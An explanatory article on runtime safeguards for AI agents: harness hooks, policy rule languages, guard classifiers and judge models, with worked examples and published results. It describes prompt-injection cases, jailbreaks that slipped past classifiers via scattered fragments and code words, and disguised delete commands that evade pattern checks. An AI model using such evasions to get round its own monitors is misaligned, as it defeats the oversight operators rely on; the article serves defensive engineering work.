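# Runtime checks on AI agents: policy rules, classifiers and judge models that can veto a tool call or a reply

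## What a hook is and where it runs in an agent's loop

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools can read files, run shell commands, query databases, send messages or transfer money, so a mistake can delete a folder or pay the wrong person. A runtime check is a test that software applies to a single action or reply while the agent is running. The test may be a list of rules, a trained classifier that gives a risk score, or a second language model that judges the action or reply against a written policy. If the check vetoes an action, the action is not carried out.

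Runtime checks are possible because a language model only produces text and cannot open a file or run a command by itself. A program around it, called the harness, passes it text, runs the tools it names and returns the results. A hook is a fixed point in the harness where outside code runs and may return a decision. The *Hooks reference* for Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, lists 33 hooks from the start of a session to its end, only about half of which can stop anything.

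### From the user's message to the final reply

The loop is short enough to write out in full:

1. The user sends a message. The harness joins it to the system prompt (the standing instructions) and to a description of the available tools.
2. The harness sends all of this to the model, which answers with text, with one or more tool calls, or with both.
3. A tool call is a structured request: the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance the shell tool `Bash` with the command `npm test`. At this moment nothing outside the conversation has changed.
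4. The harness runs the tool and collects the result.
5. The harness adds the result to the history and calls the model again, which takes the loop back to step 2.
6. Once the model answers without any tool call, that answer is the final reply.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes essentially this cycle, and other vendors' agents run it too. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, each pass in Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, is exactly one call to the model, which receives the whole conversation every time, including earlier tool calls and results. A question such as which files a folder holds takes two or three passes by Anthropic's count, while a refactoring job can chain dozens of tool calls, so a check that runs on every call has to return dozens of verdicts. Because the history goes back to the model on each pass, the model also reads anything a check writes into it,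 such as the reason for a refusal, before its next step.

A check can do the most good between steps 3 and 4, because the harness then has a precise description of an action that has not yet happened. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), the harness may check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments, or wait for a person at this point. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) treats this sort of control as part of the definition, so a program with a loop but no control over it does not count as a harness.

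### What each point can still prevent

A pre-action check runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. A post-response check runs after the model has written a reply and before the user gets it. Claude Code has hooks at both points and at several others, and it is useful to know how much has already happened when each one fires.

| Point in the loop | Claude Code event | What a hook can still do |
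|---|---|---|
| The user's message arrives | `UserPromptSubmit` | Keep the message from the model |
| The model has proposed a tool call | `PreToolUse` | Keep the tool from running, or change its arguments |
| The tool has run | `PostToolUse` | Warn the model, or replace the output it reads |
| A batch of tools has run | `PostToolBatch` | Stop the loop before the next model call |
| The reply is streaming to the screen | `MessageDisplay` | Change the text on the screen |
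| The model has finished its reply | `Stop` | Send the model back to work |

`UserPromptSubmit` fires when a person submits a prompt, when a scheduled task starts, and when a background subagent (a second agent that the first one launched) reports back. A hook there can block the message or add context beside it, but it cannot rewrite the message. Blocked text can remain in the session's transcript file on disk, so the hook can't be relied on to keep a password out of local storage.

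A `PostToolUse` hook runs too late to prevent the action. If the tool wrote a file or sent a network request, that has already happened. Anthropic does let the hook replace the tool's output before the model reads it. This can help a lot when the danger is in the output itself, such as a web page with planted instructions, but it can't undo a deletion.

Neither `Stop` nor `MessageDisplay` can withhold a reply the way `PreToolUse` can withhold a tool call. The `Stop` hook fires when the model has finished responding. If it blocks, the model must continue, with the hook's reason as its next instruction. By default, the harness overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive continuations without a tool call. In an interactive session, the reply has normally streamed to the screen before `Stop` fires, so the hook can require a better answer but cannot take back the first one. `MessageDisplay`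 runs before the text is displayed. The harness holds each batch of lines until the hook returns, and the hook can replace the text, for example to redact an access key. The replacement appears only on the screen, while the transcript and the model's own history keep the original. If the hook fails, the user sees the original too.

The pre-action hook is the one that other harnesses most clearly share. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists as equivalents `beforeShellExecution` in the code editor Cursor, an `on_tool_start` callback in the agent framework LangChain, and a `before_tool_call` decorator in CrewAI. Some block the program and others wait on an asynchronous function, but the tool call always waits for the decision. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that the lifecycle hooks in OpenAI's coding agent Codex use a vocabulary compatible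 with Claude Code's.

### A recursive delete, step by step

Anthropic's documentation explains hooks using one that blocks destructive shell commands. Suppose that, while tidying up a project, the agent proposes running `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

First, the `PreToolUse` event fires because the model has produced a tool call. The harness writes the call as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The JSON contains the tool's name (`Bash`), its input (the command string), the session's identifier, the working directory and the current permission mode.

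Next the harness checks the matcher, a filter on the tool's name. Here the matcher is `Bash`, so the hook still applies. It would not apply to a call to the file-editing tool. The harness then checks an optional condition on the arguments, here `Bash(rm *)`, which holds when any part of the command line is an `rm` command, as in `npm test && rm old.log`. For `npm test` alone, the harness skips the hook and avoids starting a script unnecessarily. When the harness cannot determine which commands a line will run, it runs the hook anyway.

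Both filters match, so the harness starts the handler, a shell script named `block-rm.sh`, and feeds it the JSON. The script extracts the command and searches it for the characters `rm -rf`. It finds them and prints a verdict, of which the important part is this:

```
"permissionDecision": "deny",
"permissionDecisionReason": "Destructive command blocked by hook"
```

The harness reads the verdict and does not run the command, so the folder is still there. It shows the model the reason for the refusal. The model now has that refusal in its history instead of a result, and has to choose its next step accordingly.

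Now change the command to `rm file.txt`. The filters match again and the script runs, but it finds no `rm -rf`, so it exits without printing anything. That silence is not an approval. The call goes on to the ordinary permission flow, in which the user's permission rules may refuse it or the harness may put a question to the user, exactly as if no hook existed. A script can therefore veto the few things it knows about and ignore the rest without opening a door. (By default, a script that crashes or times out leaves the call in the same position, which is much less comforting.)

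The script is a crude teaching example. It misses `rm -fr /tmp/build`, which does the same damage but doesn't contain the characters `rm -rf`. Anthropic calls the condition filter best-effort and recommends permission rules, a separate rule list inside the harness, for any hard limit.

### Verdicts, and what can produce them

A `PreToolUse` hook in Claude Code can return four verdicts. *Deny* stops the call and sends the model the reason. *Ask* shows the user a permission prompt that includes the reason. *Allow* skips that prompt, with some exceptions, and its reason goes only to a debug log. *Defer*, which is for unattended runs, ends the turn so that the program that started the agent can get an answer elsewhere and resume later. A hook can also modify the arguments by returning a complete replacement for the tool's input. The harness then checks the new input against the permission rules,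 so a hook cannot use a rewrite to run a forbidden command.

A hook's deny is final for that call, but its allow leaves the user's own deny and ask rules in force, which limits the harm a careless hook can do by approving a call. The Open Agent Passport, a specification for pre-action checks that Uchibeke presents, has a similar set of decisions. It can allow a call, deny it or escalate it to a person, though at publication its reference implementation did not yet support escalation. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies, the company behind the specification, so the comparisons with rival approaches deserve some caution.

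What runs at the hook is a separate choice. Anthropic supports five kinds of handler:

- a script or other local command, like `block-rm.sh`;
- a web endpoint, which receives the same JSON over HTTP and answers in the same format;
- a tool on a server that speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models;
- a prompt to a language model, which returns a yes or no and, for a no, a reason;
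- a subagent, which can read files and search code for up to 50 turns before it answers.

Scripts and endpoints can run a rule list or a trained classifier. The prompt handler is the simplest form of judge model, a language model that gets a policy and a case and returns a verdict. A subagent is also a judge, but it can open the file in question, while a prompt handler sees only the text of the hook's input. The subagent takes longer (its default time limit is 60 seconds, against 30 for a prompt handler), and Anthropic labels it experimental and recommends scripts for production work. *Harness Engineering* describes Claude Code's `PreToolUse` layer as static pattern matching, with a model-based risk classifier as a separate layer behind it. That fits the common use, but the hook can use any of these handlers. To block an action, a handler must answer while the harness waits, so scripts that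 Claude Code runs in the background cannot block anything.

### How a hook differs from its neighbours

The easiest way to tell an agent not to delete things is to say so in its system prompt, or in the project file of instructions that the harness loads at the start. The model usually complies, but the instruction is one piece of text in a long history and competes with the task, the model's own plans and any instructions on web pages it has read. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. It says organisations that write their standards into the project file have "documented an intention". A hook is a control because its code runs outside the model's reasoning. Prompt injection (planted instructions in material the agent reads) can lead a model to request a deletion, but `block-rm.sh` still checks the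 request with `grep`, a text-search program that doesn't act on those instructions.

Hooks constrain the agent, but someone who owns the machine can switch off their own hooks with one setting. Only hooks that an administrator installs through managed settings stay active after that.

Training acts earlier than a hook and more broadly. Training a model on a constitution, a policy written as general principles in plain language, changes how likely the model is to propose a bad action in any situation, including ones nobody listed. Uchibeke correctly points out that training shifts probabilities without guaranteeing any single output, and that changing the policy means retraining and redeploying the model, whereas an operator can edit a hook's policy in a text file. But a deterministic check guarantees only that the same input gets the same verdict, not that the verdict is right, and it doesn't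 cover anything its rules don't mention. Uchibeke therefore goes too far in claiming that the gap between what agents can do and what they should do is an authorisation problem and not an alignment problem. Uchibeke's own threat model excludes actions that are within the agent's authorised scope but have unintended side effects, and the main remaining safeguard against those is how the model behaves.

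A sandbox is an environment whose operating system or network limits what a process can reach. It confines whatever an action does, so it needs no description of the action. A hook receives the command `python cleanup.py` but cannot observe what the script does once it starts. NVIDIA's security guidance, which Uchibeke cites, argues against relying on application-level controls for this reason, since the application cannot monitor a subprocess after handing control to it. However, a sandbox that permits traffic to a payment service cannot distinguish a transfer of 50 dollars from one of 50,000, while a pre-action check can do so by reading the `amount` argument. Codex uses both, along with a model-based reviewer and a rule language, according to *Harness Engineering*.

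A hook can send a tool call to a person for approval by returning *ask*, which opens the permission dialog. The harness can also open this dialog without a hook, but only for calls that need permission, whereas `PreToolUse` fires before nearly every tool call, including those no person will see. Claude Code also has a `PermissionRequest` hook, which fires when the dialog is about to open and can answer for the user. If a session can't show a dialog, the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a hook decides it.

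### In what sense a hook is constitutional

That depends on the handler. The word fits when the policy behind the verdict is a constitution, which is easy to arrange with a prompt handler. Anthropic lets developers write a prompt handler's rule in ordinary words, such as "Block any Bash command that reads `.env` files" (files that often hold passwords). An operator could replace that line with a page of general principles and have a judge model apply them to each proposed action. A judge model can therefore use, at run time, the same document that another developer uses for critique and revision in training.

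The `rm -rf` script is not constitutional in this sense. It matches a pattern without applying any underlying principle, so it misses `rm -fr`. A judge with the principle "do not destroy work the user may want" would probably catch both spellings, and might also allow the deletion of `/tmp/build`, since build folders are usually disposable. But the judge is itself a language model and can make mistakes or be tricked. The harness ensures only that a working check runs on each matching call. A constitutional hook also doesn't change the inclinations the agent got from training.

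### Counting a check's mistakes

A check's false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases it blocks. Its false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of unacceptable cases it lets through. Its recall is the share of unacceptable cases it catches, which equals one minus the miss rate.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 tool calls, of which 980 are acceptable and 20 are not. The check blocks 49 of the acceptable calls and 16 of the unacceptable ones.

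- False positive rate: 49 / 980 = 5%
- False negative rate: 4 / 20 = 20%
- Recall: 16 / 20 = 80%

People misread these rates because each has its own denominator. The check wrongly vetoed only 5% of acceptable calls, but those 49 calls made up about three in four of its 65 vetoes. This happens when bad actions are rare. Overall accuracy is also misleading here, because the check was right on 947 of 1,000 calls, or 94.7%, while a check that never blocks anything would have scored 98%.

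Both rates also depend on who decided which calls were acceptable. The veto on `rm -rf /tmp/build` was correct under a policy that forbids every forced recursive delete, but very likely a false positive under a policy against destroying what the user wants to keep. Two published error rates are comparable only if their policies and labelled cases are also comparable.

Finally, the rates are per call, and agents make many calls. At a false positive rate of 5%, a job with 40 acceptable tool calls gets two mistaken vetoes on average. If the errors are independent (they often won't be, since similar commands tend to trigger the same rule), the chance of finishing the job with no mistaken vetoes is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%.

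## Rule lists that decide on a tool call before it runs

The `block-rm.sh` script amounts to a list with one rule on it. Real policies have dozens, and then it starts to matter what a rule can look at and which rule wins when two of them disagree. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness for agents that run on a user's own machine, and they write its check as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, ask, deny}

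- T is the tool, together with what the harness knows about it, such as whether it only reads data.
- A is the set of arguments: a file path, a command string, an amount of money.
- Σ (sigma) is the runtime state, for instance the session's permission mode or the working directory.
- P is the policy, meaning the rules themselves.

The model chooses the tool and the arguments. It must not be able to write to the state or the policy, because otherwise it could approve its own calls.

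A rule in Agentao consists of three tests, on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and a verdict that applies if all three pass. Rule evaluation is deterministic, but the same call can get a different verdict later if the state has changed.

### When several rules match

Suppose one rule allows shell commands in the project folder and another denies any command that reads `.env`. The command `cat .env` matches both. Agentao settles such conflicts by going through five layers in a fixed order and stopping at the first verdict:

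1. Fixed safety checks deny calls that no setting should permit. (In read-only mode, the harness also denies every tool that can change something at this stage.)
2. Per-run restrictions deny whatever the operator has ruled out for this particular job.
3. The user's or host application's own rules come next, and the first one that matches decides.
4. Presets for the current mode cover common cases. The `workspace-write` mode, for example, allows controlled file edits, asks about broad shell commands and denies destructive ones.
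5. The tool's own default applies if nothing else has matched. The harness asks if the tool's description requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

A narrow denial has to override a broad permission because the permission covers every call that the denial covers, so the denial would otherwise never have any effect. The permission still applies to all the other calls it covers.

Jin and colleagues put per-run restrictions ahead of the user's rules so that a broad permission cannot override them. Within the user's list, precedence depends only on written order, so adding "deny `cat .env`" below "allow all shell commands" has no effect.

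*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by always putting rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it. But it also lets an organisation set a general policy above the policy for a single task, which partly brings the problem back. The general policy's explicit denials are final, as they should be, but so are its explicit permissions. If the organisation allows all file reads, a narrower denial in the task's policy has no effect.

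### A refund, checked three ways

Suppose a customer-service agent proposes the call `refund(order="4417", amount=80, approved_by="manager")`. The company's policy limits the agent to refunds of at most $100, requires a manager's approval for refunds above $50, and allows only one refund per order.

The limit of $100 is easy to enforce because the check only needs to compare `amount`, which is in the call, with 100. The refund policy that Uchibeke gives for the Open Agent Passport works the same way. It requires the amount, currency and reason code to be present, and it denies a refund if the amount is over the limit, the currency is unsupported, or the reason code is not on a list.

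Approval is harder to check because the model writes the `approved_by` argument, and an instruction planted in a customer's message could lead it to write "manager". The rule therefore needs an approval record that the harness created when a manager pressed a button on a screen the agent cannot operate. The record should also name the exact refund, so that approval for $80 on order 4417 doesn't cover $90 or a second refund of $80.

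One worked example in Agentao's documentation lets an agent send a reply to a customer if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues present this as separating the model's judgement from the host's authorisation, but the model supplies the confidence figure, so in this case it authorises its own call.

The text of a call can't show whether it breaks the ban on second refunds, because a permitted first call and a forbidden second one can be identical. The check has to query the payment records, and even those may be out of date. If the payment service times out and the agent tries again, the first refund may have gone through without yet appearing in the ledger. The checking system LeanGuard handles this by recording a reservation before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the harness does not automatically retry the operation.

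So the $100 limit is a rule on the text of a call, while the other two are rules on the state of the world. The difference is easy to miss. "No more than $100" and "no more than the customer paid" sound alike, but the second needs the order record. Rules on text are fast and need no outside data. Rules on state can express far more of what a company actually cares about, but they are only as good as the records behind them. (Neither kind, applied to one call at a time, stops a long series of small refunds.)

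### Triggers and permissions: AgentSpec and Progent

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for rules of both kinds. Their introductory example is an agent that gets the request to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there may be other Bobs in the address book, so the user adds this rule:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
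enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. Here it is a proposed transfer, but it can also be a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. The check is a list of predicates (yes-or-no tests). If all of them hold, the enforcement stops the agent, asks the user, runs some fixed action, or has the model re-examine its plan. Most of the difficulty is in `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary function that somebody has to write and keep up to date.

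Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They wrote the rules for the coding and robot agents by hand from descriptions of the risks. They tested the coding agent with 30 risky prompts in each of 25 risk categories. In total, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333 (79%). The rate was 91% without two categories in which the agent's code never contained the flaw that the prompt asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

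With the rules on, the robot agent completed no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, while its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, rules adapted from earlier work prevented every violation. Checking the predicates took less than three milliseconds on average. These are good results, but the people who wrote the rules already knew the risks. The results show that the language can express the rules, but provide much less evidence about whether anyone would have thought of them beforehand.

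Progent instead lists what the agent may do. In Shi and colleagues' example, the user wants the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The policy allows the tools for reading email, and it allows `send_slack_msg` only with the recipient `alice`. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent follows it and proposes `send_email`. No rule allows that tool, so Progent blocks the call and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary.

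Nobody can write a policy that narrow by hand for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first version from the user's request alone, before any untrusted material comes in. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. These changes are dangerous because a planted email can mislead the model that writes the policy as easily as it can mislead the agent. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver (a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied) to compare the old and new policies. A change takes effect at once unless it permits a call that the old policy blocked, in which case someone has to approve it.

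Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The main experiments simulate a careless user who approves every expansion, so the solver's finding has no effect. The 1.0% therefore measures how well GPT-4o writes policies rather than testing the guarantee. The first policy alone, with no updates, cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, the figure fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the review need not take much work.

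### What LeanGuard proves

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, go furthest towards a formal guarantee. They write policies in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a system for checking mathematical proofs. The compiled policy sits between the model and its tools and admits a call only if four conditions hold together:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule failed to evaluate)

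Only rules that apply to the call affect the decision. For the refund, a permit might allow service agents to issue refunds, and the requirements might be that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and has had no earlier refund. A forbid blocks an action outright. The order of the rules makes no difference, so a broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement, no matter where the permit appears in the file.

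LeanGuard distinguishes between a condition that is false and one it could not evaluate, and it denies the call in the second case. Suppose a refund is allowed only if the order has had no earlier refund, and the refund record is missing. Software that treats missing data as "false" would conclude that the order has had no refund and send the money.

Rules can also refer to the past. LeanGuard has operators for what was true at the previous relevant event, what has happened at least once before, and what has been true continuously since some event. A policy can use these to require that the agent look up a booking before cancelling it.

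Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of a policy independently of the program that evaluates the rules, using temporal logic (a logic for statements about sequences of events). They then prove that the program and the definition agree for every possible history. The resulting theorem is that LeanGuard returns "allow" only when the call and its context satisfy the formula above under the independent definition, and that the harness runs a tool only after an "allow". Lean checks the proofs once, when it builds the policy, so checking them doesn't delay tool calls.

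This rules out a whole class of bugs, such as a time condition that the software evaluates wrongly in some rare order of events. But the step from the theorem to a claim about the real world needs three assumptions:

- The evidence is faithful. An adapter takes a snapshot of the database before each decision, and the theorem takes its contents as given.
- Every tool call that matters passes through LeanGuard.
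- The formal policy is the policy that the organisation wanted.

The proof also does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of the customer's consent. In the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong.

The evaluation used five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In τ²-bench, agents handle retail, airline and telecom customers under a written policy. The researchers turned the enforceable part of that policy into 45 rules. DTap consists of ordinary tasks and prompt-injection attacks, and LeanGuard ran on it with read-only permission. In the results below, each denial sent to the agent also identified the rule that had failed.

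| Measure | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: episodes with a violation, according to a judge model | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| DTap: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Sankar and colleagues also report that unguarded agents on τ²-bench carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, and that guarded agents carried out none. The zero shows only that LeanGuard worked as designed, because a violation here means a call that the Lean policy denies, and LeanGuard is built to block those calls.

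The judge model's figures are more informative, because the judge applied the original written policy. By its count, violations fell by about a third. Some of the remaining violations were the judge's mistakes, and others broke requirements that nobody had encoded in Lean. Task completion fell by 1.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When denials gave no reason, completion fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

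### Repeatable verdicts and wrong policies

Uchibeke supports the case for deterministic checks with a public contest in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. In the easiest tier, where the Open Agent Passport enforced a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. In the hardest tier, none of 879 did, despite a $5,000 prize.

The hardest tier's policy, however, gave the agent no capabilities at all and a spending limit of $0. An agent with its transfer tool removed would have done just as well. The contest does support one useful conclusion: players often persuaded the model, and persuading the model did not change the verdict of the code outside it. It can't tell us how a policy performs when it has to let honest transfers through, since the contest had no honest customers. (Players also chose their own tiers, so the two groups may differ.)

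On the easy tier, the same deterministic engine approved 581 of the 586 calls that reached it, because the policy permitted them.

Policies can fail in several ways, most obviously by leaving something out. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) finds that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written policies being correct and complete, and that writing them remains error-prone despite the tools Progent provides for checking them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87.3% of risky programs. Some of the misses involved system configuration files that were as sensitive as those in the examples but that the rules did not name.

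Translating a written document into rules can also make them too strict or too lax. One guideline for the robot agent was not to pour liquids in ways that lead to unsafe results, and o1 turned it into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For the driving agent, o1 turned a speed limit in fog or rain into a limit for the fast lane only.

A language model drafted LeanGuard's rules from the written policies, and people corrected them by hand. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that LeanGuard's proofs would not catch a mistake made at this stage. Two of their τ²-bench rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 of the calls that LeanGuard stopped broke only those two rules. The researchers knew about the difference and counted these calls separately, but every proof would have succeeded even if they had not known.

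A rule that checks the wording of a command can miss what the command does. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, gives the example `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which stores the name of the delete command in a variable and then runs it, so a search for `rm -rf` finds nothing. Yang's system rewrites each command in up to nine ways, for instance by filling in variables and decoding escaped characters. It then tests every version against its 170 rules and uses the most severe verdict. It gave the expected verdict in 96.7% of 630 test cases and in about 93% of those with disguised commands. Yang notes that the rules had already been patched by then, so these are not results on unseen attacks.

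Rules on what the user asks for have the same weakness. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an IBM system that matches requests to policies by keywords or text similarity. The system blocks "delete every contact in CRM" before the agent sees the request. The demonstration then supposes that an attacker has found a rewording that gets through, and the agent writes code to drop a database. A different rule, which requires a person's approval for that tool, stops it.

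It makes sense to attach rules as close to the effect as possible, because a request can be worded in many ways but the tool it calls has a single name. This approach works worst for the shell, where one tool name covers nearly everything a computer can do and the argument is itself a program.

### Default denial and its price

Rule checks can limit the harm from omissions by blocking whatever the policy does not expressly permit. A forgotten case then leads to some blocked work, which the user will notice and report, instead of a deleted database. Progent, LeanGuard and the Open Agent Passport all work this way. AgentSpec lets a call through unless a rule fires. Agentao denies unknown tools, but its last step allows any known tool that no rule mentions and whose description does not require confirmation. Agentao therefore relies heavily on descriptions, which Jin and colleagues themselves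 warn may be incomplete, out of date or manipulated. They report no measurements of how often this matters.

Default denial only blocks calls that no rule permits, though. If the company permits refunds but forgets the rule against paying twice, the second refund matches a permit and goes through. An overly broad permit can also let through calls the company meant to block.

Rule lists can also stop an agent from completing many ordinary tasks, as the results on DTap show. Tasks that needed to write data failed in travel, finance and law, and LeanGuard even blocked patient registration in the medical setting. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the 0% attack success in such domains as an upper bound on the protection to expect. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely change anything, completion stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

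Default denial therefore blocks little legitimate work where someone can list the legitimate actions in advance, as with a service desk that has a few dozen well-described tools. Such a list is much harder to write for a coding agent. LeanGuard stops general shell commands on DTap because it cannot determine their effects, and a coding agent under that rule could hardly run its own tests. An operator who wants the work done will then write a broader permit, and default denial will no longer catch any call that the permit covers.

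## Classifiers that scan prompts, tool results and replies

A rule can compare a refund with a limit because the amount is in a named field. A user's message, a web page and an agent's reply have no such fields, so developers often check free text with a guard classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to give text a risk score. Developers then don't have to foresee every wording, but the classifier makes some errors, so it can't guarantee a correct result.

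### From a score to a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the early guard classifiers, trained at Meta. The classifier reads a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The classifier's score is the probability of "unsafe" as the first token.

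A score of 0.83 doesn't block anything by itself. The harness compares it with a threshold and blocks the text if the score is higher. Take the 1,000 invented tool calls from earlier, of which 20 are unacceptable, and suppose a classifier scores all of them:

| Threshold | Unacceptable calls blocked (of 20) | Acceptable calls blocked (of 980) | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
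| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 49 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 196 | 5% | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more bad calls and blocks 147 more good ones, or 49 for each extra catch. That is worth doing only if one missed bad call does more harm than 49 needless blocks. It may well do so if the agent can delete customer records, but probably doesn't if the agent only edits drafts.

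The score can be much higher than the probability that a call is bad. In this example, 150 calls score between 0.2 and 0.5, but only 3 of them (2%) are unacceptable. Bad cases are often far more common in a classifier's training data than in use, which pushes the scores up. Developers therefore usually choose a threshold by trying several on labelled cases.

### Separate models, probes and one-word answers

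Llama Guard is a separate model that checks the conversation for unsafe content. Inan and colleagues built it from Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters. They had 13,997 prompts and replies labelled by Meta's testers, and used three quarters for training and the rest for evaluation. Its six categories include violence, criminal planning and self-harm. Because the category list is part of the input, an operator can change the policy without retraining. To train the model to use the list, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from a training example and changed the correct answer to "safe".

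For Llama Guard 3, Meta added training data on search tool calls and code interpreter abuse, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 4, the latest version listed in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, has 12 billion parameters and also reads images. In Meta's in-house test on English replies, it caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, according to the model card that NVIDIA hosts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects and has a middle category for controversial content.

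A probe doesn't need a second model to read the text. While the main model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant and σ the logistic function, which does the conversion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. But a probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

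The quickest design to set up is a general language model that has a written policy in its prompt and answers with one token. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a filter. In auto mode, a model decides whether to approve the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to, and the first stage of this check answers only yes or no. This stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff, which Anthropic counts as false positives. It missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions and 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. With 52 cases, one more miss would raise the 6.6% by about two points.

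This filter's prompt tells the model to "err on the side of blocking". The filter has no numerical threshold, but this instruction has much the same effect as a low one. The high false positive rate is tolerable because a flag only triggers a slower review.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from the written policy to the scan

Llama Guard's makers needed people to label thousands of examples. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic instead generates most of the examples from a written policy. The aim is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards would normally prevent. The method has six steps:

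1. Developers write a constitution that lists forbidden and allowed kinds of content. A constitution about chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed half helps to keep the classifier from blocking homework.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
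3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless text.
4. The developers fine-tune two language models on the result. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier gives a new score after every token, which predicts whether the full reply will be harmful.
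5. They try many pairs of thresholds and keep the pair that catches the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allows at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use.
6. In use, the input classifier scans the prompt and the output classifier follows the reply as the model writes it. The stream stops at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

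The classifiers learn from examples of the constitution and don't have to read it at run time, so they use less compute than a judge model with a long policy in its prompt. But changing the policy requires new examples and retraining.

Sharma and colleagues report on two versions whose results are easy to confuse. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody submitted one that drew out all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

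An improved version, with a constitution about chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The paid attackers had worked only on the prototype, so the strongest evidence of robustness comes from a different system than the low refusal rate.

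Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the design. Attackers scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code, so the input classifier didn't flag it. They also told the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, and the output classifier, which didn't have the prompt, let the reply through. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt.

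The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so a classifier that needs less compute checks every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier. The first classifier's threshold can be low because a false alarm triggers a second check rather than a refusal. In the final version, the first classifier is a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's and the second classifier's raw scores.

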